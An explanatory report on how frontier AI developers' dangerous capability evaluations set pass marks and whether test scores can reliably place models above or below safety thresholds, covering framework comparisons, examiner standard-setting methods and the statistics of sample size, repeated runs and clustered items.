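# Can dangerous capability evaluations tell models apart near the thresholds that trigger safeguards?

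## How a test score comes to trigger safeguards

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could help cause severe harm. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable models run these tests mainly in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that the models carry out themselves. Developers use the results to help decide which safeguards a model needs. Each developer has described dangerous abilities, known as capability thresholds, and has promised stronger protection once a model has one of them. A model below the threshold can be released with less protection. Protection can mean filters that block dangerous requests, or tighter security around the files that contain the model.

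Developers set out these thresholds and promises in frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, lists twelve developers with such a policy. The frameworks depend on tests precise enough to place a model on the correct side of a threshold. This became a practical problem in 2026 because several models came close to one.

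### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

Developers and outside specialists first write threat scenarios. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these as accounts of how a threat could materialise and end in severe harm. One scenario might involve a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon. The specialists ask what stops such a person today. If it is a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, a model that supplies that skill removes a bottleneck. The capability threshold describes a model with that kind of effect, and the evaluations are attempts to find out whether a given model has it.

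OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most explicit account of the next steps. Every model within its scope goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets a pass mark in advance, a score that signals that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. The panel considers the pass mark alongside everything else it knows, including how sound the tests were, so the pass mark alone does not settle the finding. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the panel's recommendation.

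Anthropic relies more on argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which sets out the evidence on each threat and discusses whether its models have crossed the relevant thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate, then pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

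Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an "alert threshold" ahead of each of its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. Google defines the alert threshold from test results, expert judgement and other information. The alert is meant to go off early enough that no model reaches the critical level before the next full assessment. When it goes off, Google examines how near the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may consist of resetting the alert.

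The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ, so a wrong verdict matters more under some of these rules than under others. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at its High level, and during development as well for one at its Critical level. The 2025 text also commits the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of its own critical levels. Anthropic has separated what it will do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. For models that could help with novel biological or chemical weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses, applied to a wider set of uses. It recommends much stricter protections for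 the industry, including security that would probably have to withstand well-resourced attackers, but does not commit to following that recommendation alone.

### The thresholds now in force

Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026 and was still listed as current on December 2. Google's is at version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026, and OpenAI's is at version 2, dated April 15, 2025. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop its framework further, but it was still applying the 2025 thresholds in September 2026. The table summarizes each threshold. CB-1 and CB-2 are short names for Anthropic's two chemical and biological thresholds, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.

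| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain weapons of catastrophic potential and use them | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | CBRN uplift level 1: helps actors with low to medium resources enough, in reference scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale |
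| Novel biological and chemical weapons | CB-2: stands in for the scarce experts who are now the main barrier, so that a well-funded team could do without a world-leading specialist | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle with no human involved | No separate level |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates entire operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of flaws useful in real operations. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Cyber uplift level 1: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
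| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five; or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part through automation, and seems likely to accelerate further | High: has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as assistant, against a 2024 baseline. Critical: is a superhuman research scientist, or yields a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | Acceleration level 1: its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Automation level 1: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at comparable cost |

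Nearly every cell describes a difference the model would make, to an attacker's chances or to the pace of research, and none contains a test score. The developers measure that difference from different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google's is a world without generative AI. The same model could therefore be above one company's threshold and below another's without either company having made a mistake.

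Some of the terms come with numbers. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic gives an example of a doubled pace of AI progress. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain, then a doubled pace means two such years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" come with no numbers, so someone has to decide what score on which test corresponds to them.

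*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, names company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, say this design trusts companies to choose their own practices and empowers public bodies to check the results. One choice California faces in carrying out the law is how much detail a framework must contain. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, of July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter undertake to define measurable risk tiers,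 evaluate their models rigorously, and leave a safety margin for the weaknesses of those evaluations. Neither SB 53 nor the Code prescribes a test or a pass mark, so developers still set the thresholds and are the first to judge whether a model has reached them.

### What developers count as evidence

Question sets take the fewest resources to run. The model answers written questions, and a program, a person or another model marks the answers. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice network, and test whether it succeeds. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model at length and judge how much it would help an attacker. Trials with people compare how well participants do with and without the model. Internal-use reports describe how much faster the developer's own staff work with the model. Google may rely on its own reports for the AI research thresholds,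 reasoning that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that automated tests are quick but often give only a partial view, while studies involving people take longer but reflect the real risk more closely. It also describes a shortcut called relative capability assessment, which checks whether a new model scores consistently lower than an older one already judged safe to release. This only requires ranking the models, and it is usually enough for a model well behind the frontier. A developer whose new model outscores all earlier ones cannot use this shortcut and has to test the dangerous capability directly.

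### Scores close to the pass mark

In an example with invented numbers, a test has 100 items (questions or tasks), and the model makes one run (attempt) at each. Its score is the share of runs that succeed, and the pass mark is 60%. A different 100 items of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the one that endless testing would give. If the runs are independent, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true success rate and n is the number of runs. With p at 0.6 and n at 100, the standard error is about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a measured 60% has an interval from about 50% to 70%. If one repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true success rate.

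Suppose two models have true scores of 57% and 63%, and the 60% pass mark corresponds exactly to the capability threshold. The weaker model will pass about 31% of the time, a false positive in which the developer judges the model to be above a threshold it has not crossed. The stronger model will fail about 23% of the time, a false negative. Testing will classify both models correctly only a little over half the time, though it will rank them in the right order nearly four times in five. It would almost never misclassify a model with a true score of 30% or 85%.

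So a test can separate weak models from strong ones almost perfectly and still be poor at separating models just below a threshold from models just above it. Discrimination here means this second ability, which is the one a threshold requires. More items and more runs would shrink the standard error and eventually separate the two models in the example.

They would not remove the need to assume that the pass mark is in the right place. Ranking models does not require this assumption. A thermometer with no markings can show which of two baths is hotter, but not whether either is safe for a child. If the score that really corresponds to "meaningful help for a novice" on this test is 45%, or 80%, a perfect measurement of 57% would still lead to the wrong conclusion, or to the right one only by luck.

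A false negative leads the developer to release a dangerous model with weaker safeguards than it promised. If the result is a false positive, the developer pays for safeguards it did not need, and biologists and security researchers lose access to legitimate help. Lowering the pass mark reduces false negatives but increases false positives, a trade-off Google makes with its early alerts.

Developers have begun to say openly that they cannot confidently tell which side of a threshold some models are on. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber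 ability in its coming model Astra, and it tightened its controls before it had a firm answer. Outside reviewers with good access can also reach a different conclusion from the developer. METR drew on a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive other unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

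## Turning a written threshold into a pass mark

To test for a written capability threshold, a developer chooses a task that stands in for the dangerous ability, then sets a pass mark on that task. The task can be very different from the ability the threshold describes. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that novel weapons now require. Nobody can test this directly without asking a team to build a weapon, so Anthropic measures parts of the expert's work that it can test safely, such as designing biological sequences, and compares the model with people who do this work professionally.

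Anthropic originally planned to fix its tests in advance but dropped that plan in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company reasoned that fixed tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between a tested model and the threshold, because the science of evaluation could not support such a precise figure. Anthropic now publishes its pass marks mostly in system cards, the documents it releases with each model, and can change the marks from one card to the next.

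### The marks developers have published

The table lists the main pass marks in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company released that September. AAV is a harmless virus that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells.

| Test | Pass mark | Reason given | What a result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | Above 0.80 end to end | None | A pass is one sign that the model may have crossed CB-1 |
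| Virology Capabilities Test: specialist questions with images | 0.221 | Average score of the experts who took it | A pass is one sign that the model may have crossed CB-1 |
| RNA design: predict how sequences will score, then design better ones | First mark: the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people. Second mark: the best of them | Many routes to a novel weapon involve sequence design | A fail counts against CB-2; a pass does not establish it |
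| AAV prediction: judge which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a standard protein-prediction model | The model's own knowledge then beats a specialised tool | A fail counts against CB-2; a pass does not establish it |
| CoBench: find the causes of past problems in Anthropic's own systems | 85% | A model able to replace the research staff should score at least this | A fail counts against full replacement; a pass does not establish it |
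| Pace of AI progress | Twice the baseline | The threshold itself contains this figure | Meeting it crosses the threshold, if automation is a plausible cause |

Only the last row measures something the threshold describes. The others are proxies, and some are much better justified than others. Anthropic lists the 0.80 without explaining why it is not 0.70 or 0.90. The 0.221 does have a basis, though an odd one, since a model passes by matching experts who got fewer than a quarter of the questions right. That pass mark also compares the model's knowledge with a virologist's, whereas CB-1 concerns what someone with a science degree could do with the model's help. Anthropic gives no way to convert one into the other.

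The RNA pass marks depend on who took the test. Dyno Therapeutics, the biotechnology company that runs it, has given it since 2018 to people from the "leading edge" of the American job market for biologists who use machine learning. A weaker group would have produced a lower pass mark, even though the model's abilities would be the same. Anthropic has also found that two newer ways of scoring the task separate recent models better than the original ones. It kept the pass marks on the original scores, for consistency with earlier cards and with the human results, and set none on the newer scores.

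The argument for CoBench is more explicit. Anthropic gives the model a snapshot of its code, logs and internal messages from a past date and asks for the root cause of a problem that its engineers later solved. Another model compares the answer with the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%, "and potentially much higher". Recent models score well below that.

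OpenAI has used a similar comparison with experts. In its system card for GPT-5 (2025), it set an "indicative threshold" of 36.4%, the score of the 80th-percentile expert, on TroubleshootingBench, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. Neither OpenAI's indicative thresholds nor Google's alert thresholds are decisive on their own. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its alert threshold for cyberattack but not the critical level itself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have collectively used the average expert, the 75th percentile, the 80th percentile and the best human as reference points. Each is defensible, but on a test where experts' scores differ widely, the same model could pass against one reference point and fail against another.

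### What a pass or a fail can show

Anthropic describes the RNA and AAV tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators of a model's ability to design novel biological sequences or predict their properties. If crossing a threshold requires an ability, a model without that ability has not crossed it. Having the ability does much less to show that a model has crossed it, because the model may lack something else the threshold requires.

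With the invented numbers below, failing a proxy test is stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance that its model has crossed the threshold at 20%. A model that has crossed would pass the test 95% of the time, and one that has not would pass 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has crossed drops to about 3%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 28%. Later, as models below the threshold improve, they too might pass 95% of the time. A pass would then leave the estimate at 20%.

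Passing the test may not even be necessary for a model to reach CB-2. The threshold covers chemical weapons as well as biological ones, and a model could in principle replace a scarce chemist while being mediocre at RNA design. Anthropic's own case for the test is only that sequence design feeds into many threat pathways. A failure would therefore be good evidence about the pathways that need this skill but weak evidence about the rest, and it would count for little if the testers had not brought out the model's full ability.

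In practice, Anthropic doesn't rely much on a pass or a fail when deciding which protections to apply. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scored below 0.80 on one virology task and above it on the other, and Anthropic gave it the CB-1 protections anyway. The company was already this cautious with Claude Opus 4, the first model to receive those protections, and called that decision "a precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

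Anthropic has sometimes discounted a test after a model passed it. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because models seemed to be near the test's maximum score and its targets were simulated people. The company has also stopped running a set of automated AI research tasks, after recent models beat the best human scores on many of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment as a result.

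These are reasonable criticisms of poor tests, but if a developer discovers a test's weakness only after its model passes, the pass mark can never count against the developer. A developer can avoid this by writing down, before testing, what a pass will mean and what evidence would justify disregarding it.

### How examiners set pass marks

Medical schools and licensing boards similarly have to turn "competent to practise" into a score. They have developed formal procedures for this, which educational researchers call standard setting.

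The best known is the Angoff method, which the American psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of judges first agrees on a description of the borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each judge then estimates, for each test item, the chance that such a candidate would answer correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is that judge's pass mark, and the average of the judges' pass marks is the panel's. Here is a made-up test with five items and three judges.

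| Item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Total out of 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Pass mark | 60% | 50% | 70% |

The panel's pass mark is 60%, but the three judges' individual marks span 20 percentage points. Those marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, so their average has a standard error of 10/√3, or about 5.8 points. A different three judges could easily have set the pass mark at 55% or 65%. In the earlier example of a 100-item test with a true score of 60%, the model's score had a standard error of about 4.9 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap between the score and the pass mark has a standard error of √(4.9² + 5.8²), or about 7.6 points. Adding test items would reduce only the error in the model's score, and reducing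 the error in the pass mark would take more judges.

Real panels usually discuss their estimates, look at how past candidates did on each item, and then revise, but disagreement remains. In 2006 Katharine Boursicot, Trudie Roberts and Godfrey Pell published an experiment in which staff at five British medical schools used the Angoff method on the same six clinical exercises. The pass marks varied so widely that equally able students could pass at one school and fail at another.

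The borderline-group method uses real candidates rather than imagined ones. Teachers or supervisors who know the candidates' work pick out those who are borderline, without using the test scores. The pass mark is the median score of that group. If seven candidates are borderline and score 48, 52, 55, 58, 61, 63 and 70, the pass mark is 58. The method requires evidence of competence other than the test, and enough borderline candidates to give a stable median.

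### What an equivalent would need

There is hardly a borderline group of AI models to test, because only a few models are near any threshold and the test is supposed to determine whether they are borderline. A developer could instead ask senior biologists to identify colleagues who are only just capable of the work that CB-2 describes as scarce, then give those colleagues the test. This would tie the pass mark to the relevant expertise more closely than a percentile of job-market talent does, but a model with the same score might still not be able to do the same job.

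An Angoff panel is more feasible, but its judges would find the task harder than medical examiners do, because examiners have met many weak students and nobody has met a model that can only just stand in for a world-leading weapons specialist. The judges also cannot safely imagine a person in the model's place, because a model's skills may be more uneven. A borderline student who answers the hardest questions can probably answer the easy ones, but experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found it very strong at reviewing literature and poor at judging which plans were realistic.

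That unevenness is also a reason not to use a single average. If a team needs both sound strategy and accurate technical detail, a high score on one should not make up for a low score on the other, so the panel would have to set a separate mark for each. Anthropic already has something like this in the scale its expert testers use, where the top rating for help, "comparable to world-leading expert", is close to the wording of the threshold. But the scale lacks a rule for how many experts must give that rating, and on which parts of the work, before the company would call the threshold crossed.

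The panel would need enough judges, including some from outside the company, and the company would need to publish how much they disagreed. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, points out that only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. The three-person panel in the invented example has the same weakness. Someone would also have to test whether people working with models just above the mark do noticeably better than people working with models just below it. Until then, the mark would rest on the panel's careful opinion, which is still more support than the 0.80 has in public.

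### When the threshold itself changes

All of this assumes that the written threshold doesn't change, but Anthropic reworded two of its thresholds in 2026. Until May, a model crossed the novel-weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Under version 3.3 of the policy, which took effect on May 26, the model has to be able to substitute for the scarce experts. Anthropic called this a "clarification of the intent" of the earlier wording and said its past arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold would apply equally well to the new one.

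The new wording lowers the required damage from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable or worse, so more weapons fall within the threshold. It also narrows the kind of help that counts. Suppose a model halves the time an expert team needs to develop a weapon but leaves the team as dependent as before on its leading specialist. This could well be significant help under the old wording, but it is not enough under the new wording, even though the model's test scores are the same.

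Something close to this distinction appeared in Anthropic's August risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company found that its models might give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but did not meet the new threshold. This makes it hard to accept that the rewording changed nothing, although it does not prove the models had crossed the old threshold, which also required damage far beyond COVID-19. The weaknesses Anthropic cites, such as a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement, are good evidence that a model cannot replace a leading specialist but weaker evidence that it cannot help one. Small changes in score matter less than the wording does, at least on the Virology Capabilities Test, where recent models have scored more than double the pass mark and a gain or loss of several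 points changes no verdict.

Anthropic's AI research threshold went through two revisions. In February 2026 it referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic said readers could take this to mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive, and in April it specified the first. Doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress. When Anthropic surveyed its staff about Claude Mythos Preview, they reported an average productivity gain of roughly fourfold over working without AI, while the company put the speed-up in overall progress below twofold. METR suspects that the staff overestimated, but taken at face value, these figures put the model far above the threshold if it measures productivity and below it if it measures progress. Anthropic clarified the threshold on April 2, five days before it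 published the model's system card. The timing is weak evidence that it chose the reading to suit the model, because that reading is the more natural one for a phrase about compressing years of progress.

In July Anthropic dealt with another ambiguity. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the usual pace. The tools have then doubled the rate of progress from what it would have been. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the factors slowing progress might keep cancelling out the gains from AI. It explained that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The wording now covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects, so a change in its forecast can change the verdict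 before any measurement does.

Pass marks can also change. One of Anthropic's biology tests checks whether a model can get past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. In May 2026 the company set the mark for high concern at beating every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens. By September it required beating every method for all ten. A model that beat every method for only one pathogen would have reached the high-concern mark in May but fallen below even the low-concern mark in September. By then Anthropic had come to doubt that the test was much evidence of whether the designs would work, and planned to retire it.

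In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objects mainly to changing rules as models approach them. Advance commitments are meant to bind developers even when they would rather not be bound. He finds the new AI research wording harder to parse but acceptable. On novel weapons, he thinks replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes. He expects developers to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and he wants such changes to require much stronger justification, even if that has real downsides.

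Anthropic would presumably reply that a badly worded threshold protects nobody, and it does publish each change with a reason. It also gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 wider biological safeguards than it gave weaker models, without finding that either had crossed CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong post, takes such decisions as evidence that developers need formal warning levels between the existing thresholds. Extra safeguards reduce the harm a wrong verdict could do, but the company is still free to decide how much protection to give a model that falls just short of a threshold. For the first few models after a threshold is reworded, the developer could publish its verdict under both the old wording and the new.

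## How many questions and runs a verdict needs

Even with a clear threshold and a defensible pass mark, a developer has to measure the model's score precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below the mark. This usually takes hundreds of independent items. Running the same items again takes less work than writing new ones, but it removes only part of the uncertainty in the score.

### The standard error of a score

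The formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), follows from counting a successful run as 1 and a failed run as 0, so that the average result is the true success rate, p. A success has probability p and lies 1 − p above the average, while a failure has probability 1 − p and lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent runs add up, so the number of successes in n runs has a variance of np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, so its variance is np(1 − p)/n², or p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this.

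Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, because the error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of items. The table shows this effect for a model that scores 80% on tests of different lengths, with one run per item.

| Items | Standard error (points) | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 | 55.2% to 104.8% | 49.0% to 94.3% |
| 40 | 6.3 | 67.6% to 92.4% | 65.2% to 89.5% |
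| 100 | 4.0 | 72.2% to 87.8% | 71.1% to 86.7% |
| 300 | 2.3 | 75.5% to 84.5% | 75.1% to 84.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 77.5% to 82.5% | 77.4% to 82.4% |

The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors each way, relies on the normal approximation, which treats the distribution of possible scores as a bell curve. This works poorly with few items. If a model gets 8 of 10 right, the interval's upper end is 105%, which is impossible. The problem is worse when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval avoids both problems by calculating a standard error for each possible true rate, rather than one from the observed score. It includes every rate that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed score.

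In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores. With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on shorter tests. The researchers recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones, and note that specialised tests often have only tens or hundreds of items because experts are expensive.

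*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) tested three models on the same security task, with 18 runs each. One model failed 39% of its runs, with a Wilson interval of 20% to 61%. The other two never failed, but their intervals still include failure rates as high as 18%.

### Telling 75% from 80%

Suppose the pass mark is 80%, as on Anthropic's virology planning tasks, and a model's true score is 75%. The developer wants to show that the model is below the mark using a two-sided 5% test. If the true score were exactly 80%, this test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time, half the time above the mark and half below. The developer also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

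For the test to report a difference, the measured score has to be at least 1.96 standard errors below 80%, using the standard error for a true score of 80%, which is 0.40/√n. For this to happen 80% of the time, the cutoff has to be 0.84 standard errors above 75%, using the standard error for a true score of 75%, which is 0.433/√n. These two distances have to fit inside the five-point gap:

1.96 × 0.40/√n + 0.84 × 0.433/√n = 0.05

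The developer therefore needs about 530 independent items (n ≈ 528). A gap of 20 points would take about 36 items, a gap of 10 points about 140, and a gap of 2 points about 3,200.

With only 100 items, the same calculation gives a power of about 26%. A developer that applies safeguards unless the score is clearly below 80% will therefore usually apply them to this 75% model unnecessarily. If the developer instead withholds safeguards unless the score is clearly above 80%, it will miss a model with a true score of 85% nearly four times in five. Because a small test usually leaves the developer's default in place, a finding of "no significant difference from the pass mark" is not evidence that a model is safe.

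### Why more runs cannot replace more items

A developer could run each of 100 items five times, but the 500 results would be less informative than one run on each of 500 different items. Some items are easy for the model and others are nearly impossible, so the score depends on which items the test happens to contain, and repeat runs do not change that.

The variance of a single result has two parts. The between-item variance, B, measures how much the model's success rate differs from one item to the next. The within-item variance, W, measures how much the result changes when the model tries the same item again. With N items and R runs of each, the standard error of the average score is √((B + W/R)/N). Adding items reduces the contribution of both variances to this error, while adding runs reduces only that of W.

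At one extreme, a model always solves half the items and never solves the other half, so W is zero and repeating the test adds no information. At the other extreme, the model has a 50% chance of solving each item, so B is zero and running an item again is as informative as adding a new one.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both parts on 99 recent programming problems. They ran 16 models five times on each problem with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that benefited most.

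In their data, differences between items accounted for about 74% of the variance of a single run. If that also held for a 100-item test and a model with a true score of 75%, the standard error would be 4.3 points with one run per item, 3.9 with five, and 3.7 with infinitely many. Someone who treated the 500 results from five runs as independent would calculate 1.9 points, about half the correct 3.9. In the example with an 80% pass mark, unlimited runs per item would reduce the items needed from about 530 to about 390.

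These percentages will not apply to every test. Zhou and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers fairly consistent, and most of their problems were either easy or very hard for a given model. Repeats help more when many items are of medium difficulty. For example, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic assumes that items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in which case unlimited repeats would remove two thirds of the variance and narrow the interval by about 42%.

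The cost of writing new items is another reason to repeat existing ones. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a second run per item becomes worthwhile once a new item costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and that five runs per item are best when it costs about 88 times as much. A question that a virologist has to write and check could easily cost more than that. Two or three runs are also enough to estimate B and W, which the developer needs to know whether more runs would help.

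### Items that come in groups

Test writers often base several questions on one source, such as ten questions about the same laboratory procedure. A model that misunderstands the procedure may get most of them wrong, so these ten questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Statisticians measure this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent items that would provide the same precision. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the example would need about 1,000 items instead of 530.

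The correlation can be much higher. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many versions. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With ten versions of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The usual 95% intervals, which ignored the grouping, contained the true score only about half the time.

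Qiu found a much weaker effect from grouping on a test of software engineering tasks. Tasks from the same code repository had a correlation of about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random. Miller found that accounting for groups roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. Because the effect varies between tests, a developer needs to estimate the correlation for its own.

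A standard correction, clustered standard errors, uses the differences between groups to widen the interval. It becomes unreliable when there are few groups, and with a single group there are no differences to use. Qiu got much better intervals by estimating the correlation from earlier results on other items or other models. Developers of dangerous capability evaluations may well face this problem. Anthropic's DNA-screening test, for example, covers ten pathogens. If results for the same pathogen tend to be correlated, designing more sequences for each would not make up for having only ten pathogens.

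### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models take the same test, a developer can subtract one model's score from the other's on each item. This paired comparison removes most of the variation that comes from items being hard or easy for both models, so it can detect much smaller differences than comparing two separate averages.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for a test of 164 programming problems on which the models score about 50%. With one run per problem, a difference between two models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison, or 8 points in a paired one. Pairing and averaging over many runs together reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

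Repeated runs help much more when comparing two models than when comparing one model with a fixed pass mark. Pairing the models' results on each question removes most of the variation in difficulty. Wang finds that the larger remaining source of error is then usually randomness in the models' answers, which repeated runs reduce. Small differences can still take many questions to detect. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a three-point difference with 80% power takes about 970 questions, and he suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

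Pairing works well for the shortcut of showing that a new model is weaker than one the developer has already judged safe. It helps less with a pass mark, which is usually just a number, with no answers to individual items to compare against. If the mark is based on experts who answered the same items, and the developer kept their individual answers, it could compare the model with them item by item. Otherwise, it would need a reference model that it had good reason to place at the threshold, and no developer has published one.

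### Showing that an ability is absent

On the most dangerous tasks, developers often hope to report that the model never succeeded. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which this chance is 5%. After 10 runs without a success, the limit is 26%. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The limit falls to about 3% after 100 runs without a success, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299. For more than about 30 runs, 3 divided by the number of runs is a good approximation of the limit.

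*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that cause damage during routine business tasks. On several tasks, one model caused no damage in eight runs, but the two-sided 95% interval for its true rate still went up to 37%. A one-sided limit, as in the previous paragraph, would be 31%. On another task, the same model caused damage in 4 of 16 runs. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem three times in four.

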